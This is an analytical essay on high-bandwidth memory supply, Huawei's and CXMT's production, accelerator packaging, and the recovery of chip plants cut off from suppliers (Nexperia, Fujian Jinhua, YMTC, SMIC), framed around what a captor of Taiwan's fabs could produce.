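A fab with enough photoresist, gas and power still produces only processor dies. Each die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to become part of an accelerator, and TSMC doesn't make HBM.

### How HBM is made

HBM is a stack of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches thousands of vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals and power through each die. Grinding machines then thin the wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre. Other machines cut out the dies and stack eight or twelve of them on a base die, which manages the data going in and out of the stack. Tiny solder bumps connect each layer to the next.

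An HBM stack has 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. Only very short, densely packed wires can carry that many signals, so the stack has to sit within millimetres of the processor.

Memory stacks with more layers are more likely to fail. If each layer bonds correctly 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work but only 78% of twelve-layer stacks. The thin dies can also crack or warp, and heat builds up in the middle of the stack. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that even the leading suppliers still struggle with these problems in twelve-layer HBM4.

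### What a processor can do without it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from memory. A processor holding 100 GB of weights can read them all 40 times a second if its memory delivers 4 TB a second, but only 16 times if it delivers 1.6 TB. Each reading can serve many users, but a faster processor with the same memory wouldn't read the weights more often.

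Reading a user's prompt demands less of the memory, because the processor can work on all the tokens at once and does far more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei has designed an accelerator for this stage, the Ascend 950PR. The research group Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), however, lists 112 GB of HBM on a card built on the same chip. Huawei doesn't say who makes its memory. If Epoch is right, a country that seized chip plants but had no HBM could still build accelerators, though they would be poor at generating text and at much of training.

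### Who makes HBM, and how much comes from Taiwan

SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. SK Hynix makes its HBM wafers in South Korea. It is building a packaging plant in Indiana, but that plant is designed to use wafers shipped from Korea, according to The Korea Herald's *Wafers will stay in Korea*.

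Micron is American, but Taiwan is one of its most important manufacturing bases, with more than 15,000 employees. World Journal reports that Micron's largest site there, in Taichung, makes advanced DRAM and HBM and packages and tests the HBM stacks. Micron opened a second HBM packaging plant in the city on 15 October 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities*, 2026). It has also bought a site in Tongluo, about 15 miles away, where it plans to make more DRAM, including HBM (Micron, 2026).

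So a state that took the whole island, and not just TSMC, would also capture HBM plants. If it restored a quarter of their production, it might have about 170,000 stacks a month, slightly more than the 160,000 assumed in the earlier examples. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and assumes that they use 52% of the world's HBM. At eight stacks each, that implies a world supply of about 90 million stacks. Micron makes about 16 million a year if its share of stacks is close to its share of revenue. The 170,000 figure also assumes that half of Micron's stacks come from Taiwan, which is a guess.

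Micron's plants might also be somewhat easier to run than TSMC's. Micron makes its HBM4 with a DRAM process called 1-beta, which doesn't need EUV. Its next process, 1-gamma, is the first that does, according to Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, has engineers who already work without EUV and could be sent to Taichung.

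But like TSMC's fabs, the plants depend on American and Japanese machines, foreign materials and experienced staff. Donghui Lu, who chairs Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, said two weeks before the new packaging plant opened that the hard work of installing and adjusting its machines was still to come. He named machine deliveries, engineers and special materials as the main limits on Micron's growth in Taiwan, according to 聯合新聞網's Chinese-language report *美光台中 HBM 先進封裝二廠本月中啟用 桃園 EUV 新廠預計2028年上線*. An embargo would make all three harder to obtain.

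### Huawei's dies and the memory to go with them

Huawei's experience since 2024 is the closest precedent for a Chinese company getting TSMC dies without a secure supply of memory. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, and got 2.9 million dies from them. An Ascend 910C takes two dies and eight HBM stacks, so the dies were enough for about 1.45 million accelerators, which would need 11.6 million stacks.

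Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that China had bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between Washington's announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the date they took full effect. That was slightly more memory than the TSMC dies needed, but SMIC was making Ascend dies too. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to finish 805,000 accelerators in 2025, although the available dies would have been enough for nearly 1.2 million. For 2026, they thought Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. They put the figure at more than 5 million if memory were no constraint and all of China's advanced logic capacity went to Ascend dies.

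Huawei did better than that, mainly by changing the memory. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators, the same number The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
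| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only half of these have HBM, if Epoch has identified the 950PR's memory correctly, and about a third of those with HBM use Chinese stacks. The stockpile will probably run out this year. The figure for smuggled memory is very uncertain because Epoch infers it from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

### Epoch's comparison with Nvidia

Epoch compares the two companies' output by converting each accelerator into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on peak arithmetic speed. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, and a 910C as roughly 0.8. Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, the figure reaches 6%. Huawei's useful work relative to Nvidia's is probably lower,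 because its software is less mature.

Epoch then estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It starts from estimates by SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Wang, Patel and their colleagues work, that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and adds another 10% from XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan. By comparison, Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in the next two years.

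On these assumptions, Huawei's output grows to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's, up from about 0.5% in 2026. Epoch assumes that memory is the limit, so its figures would be too high if logic dies or packaging ran short first. The figures also share their most important input with SemiAnalysis's forecasts, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

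Smuggling HBM would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, where Chinese HBM alone would give it 3.2% of Nvidia's total that year.

Epoch also splits the gap into two factors, which helps to show what a seizure could change. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte:

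73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 the memory gap has shrunk to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte has grown to 9:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

TSMC's fabs could help Huawei with the second factor. If Huawei could make processors as good as Nvidia's and pair them with the same Chinese memory, its output from that memory would rise up to 2.7 times in 2026 and up to 9 times in 2028, to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The actual gain would be smaller because slower Chinese HBM would leave the better processors idle while data loads. The fabs would still become more valuable to China as its memory supply grew. Epoch's percentages would no longer apply after a seizure because Nvidia would have lost TSMC's Taiwanese fabs.

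### CXMT's progress

CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier. Wang and colleagues expect it to be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Hardly any of its revenue comes from HBM.

In late October, The Standard carried a Reuters report that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its output was usable. SK Hynix's yield is around 70%. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and that production at XMC was unconfirmed. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM this year therefore looks somewhat high.

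Wang and colleagues break down the yield of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3. About 35% of the DRAM dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If every layer is equally likely to fail, a 70% assembly yield for eight layers implies a 95.6% success rate per layer, and only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

Suppose a wafer holds 500 DRAM dies. At CXMT's yields, 175 of them work, which is enough for about 22 stacks, and 15 of those survive. The 160,000 stacks a month in the earlier examples would take about 10,500 wafers a month, a small part of CXMT's total. A government that wanted accelerators above all else could order CXMT to switch many more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. At the same yields, 100,000 wafers a month would supply about 190,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

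CXMT has a commercial reason not to do this voluntarily, because ordinary DRAM is more profitable than HBM at today's prices and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. An order from Beijing would not be enough, because the company also needs machines to make the copper-filled holes and assemble the stacks. US rules restrict some of the tools for the holes, but CXMT can still buy others from Japan, and most stacking machines are uncontrolled. It is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. China's memory shortage could therefore ease considerably within two or three years, with or without a seizure.

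CXMT's own history shows how long such work takes. The company began in 2016 and made its first annual profit in 2025. It started with designs from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. It obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents and a licence to its patents, and hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years in development at Qimonda and its parent companies. He could tell CXMT's engineers which of the old design choices to keep. The company also recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it.

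### Packaging the accelerator

TSMC's CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work:

1. The packaging plant prepares an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that will connect the processor to its memory. In the original version of CoWoS the interposer is a slice of silicon. Newer versions use small silicon bridges set in a cheaper material.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer, align them to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and melt the solder bumps that join them.
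3. A resin fills the gaps and hardens around the dies. The plant then grinds down the back of the interposer to reach its vertical connections, and cuts the wafer into modules.
4. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small, many-layered circuit board that spreads the fine connections out to the coarser ones of a server board. After adding a lid to carry away heat, the plant tests the finished accelerator.

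TSMC does this packaging in Taiwan, at Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan, and other Taiwanese companies such as ASE do some of the later steps. TSMC's target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month is far more than a captor would need. About 16 modules the size of Nvidia's Blackwell fit on one wafer, so 20,000 accelerators a month would take 1,250 wafers, or 1% of the target. At that volume, a captor could run one line and strip the others for parts.

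A captor would still need substrates. Companies in Taiwan and Japan, such as Unimicron and Ibiden, make the substrates for the leading accelerators, and nearly all of these substrates use an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. The captor might seize the Taiwanese substrate plants too, but shipments of the film would stop. Each substrate's wiring also suits only one type of module, so a stock of Nvidia substrates would be no use for Huawei's chips without a redesign.

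The packaging machines also come mostly from abroad. Japan's Disco makes the grinders and many of the cutting machines, while Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria are leading suppliers of the most precise bonding machines. Losing their engineers would do less damage than losing ASML's, because China has decades of packaging experience at companies like JCET and Tongfu and has been free to buy much of this equipment. China accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI. Chinese toolmakers are also developing replacements.

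A captor could leave TSMC's packaging plants idle and send the dies to the mainland, where Chinese companies could package them alongside Huawei's. The main drawback would be wasted memory. Epoch assumes that 80% of Huawei's modules work, compared with more than 98% of TSMC's, so the same number of memory stacks would yield over a fifth more accelerators at TSMC's rate. This would matter when memory limits production, but a captor would get TSMC's rate only if its packaging engineers stayed and cooperated.

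### Korean-owned plants in China

China could try to get memory without an invasion by taking over three large memory fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix own on the mainland.

| Plant | Product | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND, about 200 layers | 40% of its NAND |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND, 192 layers | 30% of its NAND |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM, mostly on the 1a process | 30–40% of its DRAM |

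NAND is flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Data centres need a lot of it, but it can't replace HBM. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* describes all of Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese operations as limited to conventional memory.

SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi would be the most useful one to seize, since HBM is made from DRAM. It can process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, about 90% of them on 1a, the fourth generation of 10 nm-class DRAM, according to a Korean press report reproduced on SemiWiki (2026). But 1a needs EUV machines, which the plant can't import, so SK Hynix does the EUV step in Korea and the rest in Wuxi. If China seized the plant, the company could stop doing the EUV step at once.

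The captor could go back to 1z, the previous process, which SK Hynix ran in Wuxi until recently and which doesn't need EUV. CXMT's main process is roughly equivalent, so its engineers would find much of 1z familiar. They would probably learn a good deal from SK Hynix's machines, records and staff. However, the plant would mostly add ordinary DRAM wafers, and CXMT already has ten times as many as it plans to use for HBM this year. Wuxi has no known HBM production line, so the plant would do little for the parts of HBM production where CXMT is weakest.

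The Korean plants also depend on American machines, especially for etching. In 2023 Washington made them "validated end users", which let them import approved equipment without separate licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended that status for all three plants on 31 December 2025, and expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year as a result (*Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). The United States then granted the companies an annual licence for 2026. According to The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, as of early November SK Hynix was still negotiating the 2027 licence for equipment to maintain Dalian, and officials had held up approval for machines to expand it.

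The Commerce Department said in 2025 that it would license the plants' existing operations but not upgrades or expansion. But Samsung and SK Hynix say they are upgrading the plants in consultation with Washington. According to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, Samsung is converting Xi'an to 286-layer NAND and aims to make 40,000 such wafers a month by December 2027. It is not clear which licences the companies have received.

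After a seizure, Washington could let the licences lapse and stop the supply of parts. The plants would probably cope better than an EUV fab, because Chinese companies have made the most progress on the kinds of machines these plants use. According to The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*, Samsung and SK Hynix have spent about two years testing etching machines from China's AMEC, partly because they feared the United States would restrict servicing. Samsung denies that it has tested them for its Chinese plant.

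Beijing may gain more from these plants by leaving them under Korean ownership. As long as SK Hynix makes over 30% of its DRAM in Wuxi, South Korea has a strong reason to hesitate before joining an embargo. China would lose that leverage if it seized the plant. It may also be able to buy some of what it wants. TrendForce's *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026) reports that SK Hynix is considering selling a stake in its Chongqing packaging plant, which mainly handles NAND, and that possible buyers include Chinese investment funds and chip companies.

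## Chip plants that were seized or cut off from suppliers

No army is known to have captured a leading-edge logic fab. Companies have built such fabs in only a few places, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Ireland and Israel. The closest evidence comes from plants that changed hands in a legal dispute or lost suppliers to export controls. These plants all escaped war damage and kept some of their staff and suppliers, but a captor in Taiwan might have neither advantage.

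### Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

Nexperia makes more than 110 billion diodes, transistors and simple logic chips a year, many of them for cars. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Before the dispute, Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to China for packaging. Its Dongguan plant handled about 70% of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Smaller plants in Wuxi, Malaysia and the Philippines packaged the rest.

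On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff without permission. The government feared that Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, would move the company's technology and production to China. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech. The court also put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. A Wingtech subsidiary kept the last share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see company information, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

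The European fabs kept working under these orders, with the same staff and suppliers. The disruption began in China when Beijing restricted exports of Nexperia's chips on 4 October, and Honda had to suspend production at factories in China and Japan. Nexperia's Chinese managers then stopped obeying head office. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), they took the company seals (which authorise contracts in China), opened new bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. Nexperia says they also refused to pay for wafers from Europe. Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October.

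The Chinese units also lost access to head office's computer systems. Caixin's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026) reports that Nexperia disabled the accounts of every employee in China on the evening of 3 March 2026, cutting off their access to Office 365 and SAP, the software that manages its orders. Reuters reported that this disrupted order processing for customer-supplied wafers, and that the Chinese unit had most operations running again by 6 March.

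Nexperia (2026) denies locking any manufacturing systems and says the Chinese staff resolved any side effects within hours. It also says the Chinese managers had been separating their network since late 2025 and had moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production. Those preparations may explain why the cutoff did so little damage. TSMC keeps its main production systems in Taiwan, so a captor would have more to fear from staff deleting files before they left than from a foreign head office.

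### Testing the eleven-month claim

Nexperia China could use its stocks at first. In a second update on 14 November 2025, Nexperia estimated that the Chinese plants had enough wafers and finished products for several months. Nexperia had shipped wafers throughout October, while Beijing was holding back finished chips.

The Chinese unit meanwhile looked for wafers in China. Its most likely supplier was WingSkySemi, a Shanghai fab run by Zhang Xuezheng with a stated capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*. In March 2026 Nexperia China announced small batches of bipolar devices, rectifiers and parts that protect circuits from static electricity, all made from 300 mm wafers, which Nexperia doesn't use in Europe. Transistor wafers came later and reached only trial production in July and August, according to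 Yicai Global.

At a launch event in Shanghai on 23 August, Nexperia China's managers said they had begun mass production on 300 mm wafers less than eleven months after the wafer cut-off, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). They appear to have counted from the Dutch order, but it took about ten months from the actual end of wafer deliveries. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) adds that the company claimed complete Chinese supply chains for its logic chips and for MOSFETs, a common type of transistor.

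But Wingtech's revenue fell 94% in the first half of 2026, to 1.51 billion yuan (about US$225 million), and it lost 406 million yuan, Global Times reports. The company expected its shortage of transistor wafers to narrow gradually from the second half of the year, so it had apparently not yet replaced everything it used to get from Europe.

However, the 94% fall greatly exaggerates the damage to chip production. It implies revenue of about 25.3 billion yuan a year earlier, more than three times what all of Nexperia earns in six months. Most of that revenue came from assembling phones and other devices, a business Wingtech has since sold. Tom's Hardware reports that Wingtech had also reclassified Nexperia as a company it no longer controlled, so the European half's revenue disappeared from Wingtech's accounts.

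The remaining revenue gives a better idea of what the Chinese plants sold. Nexperia earned about US$2.04 billion in 2025. If the 70% of shipments that passed through Dongguan brought in 70% of that revenue, they earned about US$710 million every six months. Wingtech's US$225 million is just under a third of that, even if all of it came from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

The number of chips delivered suggests a stronger recovery. Nexperia China says it delivered more than 40 billion in eleven months. At its earlier rate, Dongguan would have shipped about 71 billion in that time, so the Chinese unit delivered around 57% of that amount. But some of those chips must have been made from European wafers already in stock, and the total doesn't show how many were made from new Chinese wafers.

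In November Nexperia China said its local supply chain now covered everything from design to manufacturing, but it was still moving existing product lines to the new wafers, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). The claim therefore seems fair for some products but premature for the full range. Nexperia China also says it now delivers much faster, though reports differ on the old delivery time. ABC Color gives 12 to 16 weeks for some parts, while China Daily gives 12 to 16 months for car chips. Weeks are much more plausible for such simple products.

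A captor in Taiwan could not expect to recover this quickly. Nexperia China had lost its wafers, but it still had its packaging plant and staff, and Chinese fabs already made similar products. WingSkySemi, for example, was selling comparable MOSFETs under its own name before the split. Many Nexperia products have just one transistor, while each of the two dies in an Nvidia Blackwell processor has 104 billion, and no Chinese fab can supply a substitute for TSMC's 3 nm wafers.

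### The half that kept the wafer fabs

The European half could still make wafers but had lost most of its packaging. It sold some wafers directly to customers, who could have them packaged elsewhere. It also began expanding its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines and bought additional capacity from other manufacturers.

Nexperia's revenue outside China was US$300.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to IO+'s *Nexperia remains profitable without its Chinese division* (2026), and US$355.6 million in the second, according to Nexperia (2026). Within nine months of losing Dongguan, the European half had reached 69% of the whole company's 2024 quarterly average of about US$515 million. Demand from AI data centres helped, and some of the revenue came from customers who wanted a supplier independent of China.

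The recovery was expensive. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and wrote down much of the value of the business. Before those losses, it made an operating profit of US$414 million in 2025.

Nexperia's two halves were still separate in early December 2026, although the Dutch government had suspended its order in November 2025 and Beijing had eased its export restrictions. The interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that they could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). But Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech had rejected a plan that would leave it with the Chinese operations and a minority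 stake in the rest. Officials appointed by the Dutch court were preparing to look for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The courts may keep Nexperia divided for years. In August 2026, a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in its five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that the Dutch court's investigation could last as long.

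Nexperia's experience weakens the case for a coerced purchase of TSMC's shares. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia but lost control of the European fabs within about a week. The European managers had a court's backing but lost the Dongguan plant almost as quickly. In both cases, local staff and the local government decided who ran the site. If Chinese investors bought a majority of TSMC, its managers in Arizona could break away the same way, probably with Washington's support. The buyers would then have only the plants in Taiwan and China, and only as long as the staff there accepted them.

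### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

The Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua had much less to fall back on when it lost its suppliers. The company started in February 2016 and built a US$6 billion plant in Jinjiang, largely with local government money. By the autumn of 2018 it had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line that made 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was months away from starting full production, planned at 60,000 wafers a month. The technology came from a partner, the Taiwanese foundry UMC.

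At the end of October 2018 the US Commerce Department banned exports to Jinhua, and the Justice Department accused the company of stealing secrets from Micron. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* reports that Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement, KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers, and ASML left within days, abandoning its work on a second production line. In many cases Jinhua's employees found out only after the foreign engineers had gone.

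UMC suspended its joint research with Jinhua on 31 October. So at almost the same time, Jinhua lost the people who understood its machines and the company developing its process. Bloomberg found that expansion had stopped, although Jinhua intended to keep the pilot line running and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA was still delivering equipment. News reports in January 2019 said Jinhua would halt production that March because it was running out of supplies.

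Jinhua eventually restarted. By November 2026 it was making 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, about 90% of them for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 67 to 83% of its original target, eight years after the ban. The estimate relies largely on anonymous sources, and Jinhua didn't answer the site's questions. It is unclear when the company restarted or where it got the machines for the additional wafers.

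Jinhua's plant makes DDR4, an older type of computer memory, on a 25 nm process. DDR4 is now selling well because the large memory makers are moving to newer products, and its price rose by as much as 50% in the first quarter of 2026. Jinhua found a market for chips that might have been hard to sell a few years earlier, and Huawei had its own reasons to want a Chinese supplier. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft charges in 2024, but by then it had lost more than five years.

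Comparison with CXMT gives an idea of the ban's effect. CXMT also began in 2016 and was another company that Beijing hoped would give China its own memory industry. In late 2018 analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both companies to be forced out of the market. CXMT kept its foreign suppliers for much longer and now has three fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month.

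The ban explains only part of the difference. CXMT had Qimonda's designs to build on, while Jinhua had no mature process of its own once UMC withdrew. Because Jinhua lost both UMC and the toolmakers, we can't tell how it would have done if it had lost only the toolmakers.

If most of TSMC's staff stayed, a captor would have a workforce that already knew how to run the plant's process, which Jinhua never had. If most of them left, the captor would be closer to Jinhua's position, but at a much more difficult node. Chinese toolmakers are stronger than they were in 2018, so a plant like Jinhua might recover faster today.

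### China's advanced fabs since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States stopped American companies and citizens from supporting Chinese fabs that made logic chips at 16/14 nm and below or flash memory with 128 layers or more. American toolmakers withdrew staff from the most advanced fabs, including those of YMTC and SMIC, and could no longer send many types of machine to them. In December the US government also put YMTC on its trade blacklist.

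Unlike Jinhua, both companies kept producing. They already had working processes, thousands of experienced engineers and large numbers of installed machines.

YMTC's two fabs in Wuhan can now process about 200,000 wafers a month, and a third is due to start in late 2026 or 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reports that YMTC's share of NAND flash memory revenue rose from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% in the first quarter of 2026. The company ranked third in the world for NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

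YMTC's technology has advanced too. Most of its products have 160 or 232 layers, but its newest die has 294, about as many as the memory Samsung plans to make in Xi'an. YMTC makes the memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bonds the wafers together. Samsung licensed YMTC's patents on this method in February 2025.

YMTC succeeded partly because flash memory doesn't need EUV. Manufacturers fit more data on a chip mainly by stacking more layers, which requires very good etching and deposition machines, the kinds of tools Chinese toolmakers make best. YMTC's success is therefore good evidence about the Korean memory plants in China and weaker evidence about TSMC's logic fabs.

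SMIC makes logic chips, so its record is more relevant to Taiwan. Its combined capacity at 22 nm and below was 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and could reach 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The goal is to increase output at 7 nm and 5 nm fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Huawei is also adding two plants, though it is unclear who owns them.

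SMIC has made much less progress in shrinking its chips. It already had a 7 nm process in 2022, and Tom's Hardware describes the process it uses for Huawei's Ascend 950PR as still 7 nm class. During the same period TSMC went from 3 nm to 2 nm. The controls have evidently held back SMIC's technology more than its output. A captor could tolerate a similar lack of progress for a while, because TSMC's captured processes would already be ahead of SMIC's and the captor would only need to keep them running.

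### SMIC's yields and cycle time

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does at a similar node, but doesn't give a figure. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put SMIC's yield at about 40%.

A yield of 40% may be better than it sounds. If it applied to an 800 mm² die, the Poisson model would imply a defect density of

−ln(0.40) / 8 = 0.11 per cm²

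This is close to the lower of the two defect densities in the earlier examples, at which a fab could make large AI dies in quantity. But the insiders may have been counting partly disabled dies as good, or talking about smaller chips. If the 40% was for a 100 mm² phone chip, the defect density would be 0.92 per cm², and almost no large dies would work without spare blocks. Huawei's output of AI processors makes the lower defect density more likely.

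SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes. A longer cycle time doesn't in itself reduce the number of wafers a fab finishes each month, but it means more wafers are in progress at any time.

At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have 160,000 wafers in progress, including those being packaged, compared with 60,000 at TSMC. A fault found late could therefore ruin many more wafers at SMIC, and its engineers would learn more slowly. If they waited for finished processors before each correction, they could complete three rounds of corrections in two years, compared with eight at TSMC.

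The multiple exposures explain some of the delay, because they add steps. Another possible reason is that SMIC runs scarce machines almost without pause. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a wafer spends at a machine, including the wait, is

processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the machine's available time that it is busy. At 80%, the wafer spends five times as long at the machine as the processing takes. At 92.5% it spends about 13 times as long, which is enough to turn three months into eight.

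Breakdowns have the same effect, since they leave fewer hours for the same work. If a machine is busy 80% of the time and then loses 13.5% of its hours to repairs, it has to be busy for 92.5% of the remaining hours. Wafers arrive at real machines less randomly than the model assumes, but the model still shows that fairly modest maintenance problems could slow a fab a great deal.

A captor could avoid some of this delay by starting fewer wafers than its machines could handle. Wafers would then spend less time waiting, and engineers would see the results of their corrections sooner. The captor would also need to save spare parts and photoresist, which is another reason to start with a small operation. If a captured TSMC fab were as slow as SMIC, it would produce its first processors about eight months after every machine was working again.

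### The suppliers that stayed

SMIC and YMTC kept some foreign suppliers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose servicing the MATCH Act would restrict. SMIC also kept its Japanese photoresist suppliers.

American toolmakers also still sell a lot of equipment in China, because the controls leave out most older processes. Lam Research recently earned about 35% of its quarterly revenue there and Applied Materials about 30%, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). Many machines can serve both older and newer processes, so a government that wants to control only the newer processes has to know which ones each plant is running.

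The case of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, shows how difficult it is to cut a plant off from suppliers. In 2025 its subsidiary Huali began developing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai plant that was officially a 28 and 22 nm fab, with help from SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. In 2026, more than three years after the US export controls took effect, the Commerce Department told Lam, Applied Materials and KLA to stop supplying the plant and another Hua Hong site. Huali still aims to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Reuters reported that it may be able to replace the American machines with Chinese or other foreign ones.

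After an invasion of Taiwan, the United States and its allies could end all of this trade, including trade for older processes and with plants that are now permitted. SMIC's record since 2022 is therefore a better guide to how a seized plant would perform if the allies disagreed and some suppliers kept working with it than to how it would perform under a complete embargo.

### What separated recovery from failure

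The table compares the plants. For Nexperia, the recovery times run from the loss of the wafers or the packaging plant in October 2025.

| Plant | Technology | What it lost | What it kept | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia, China | Diodes, transistors and simple logic | European wafers and head-office software | Packaging plants, staff and Chinese wafer makers | Trial production of transistor wafers after about nine months; perhaps a third to just over half of earlier sales or shipments |
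| Nexperia, Europe | The same | Most of its packaging | Wafer fabs, staff and suppliers | 69% of the whole company's earlier revenue after nine months |
| Fujian Jinhua | DRAM, now at 25 nm | Foreign engineers, new machines and its technology partner | A pilot line and Chinese toolmakers | 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month after eight years |
| YMTC | Flash memory, up to 294 layers | American engineers and many new machines | Staff, process and other foreign suppliers | Kept producing; now about 200,000 wafers a month |
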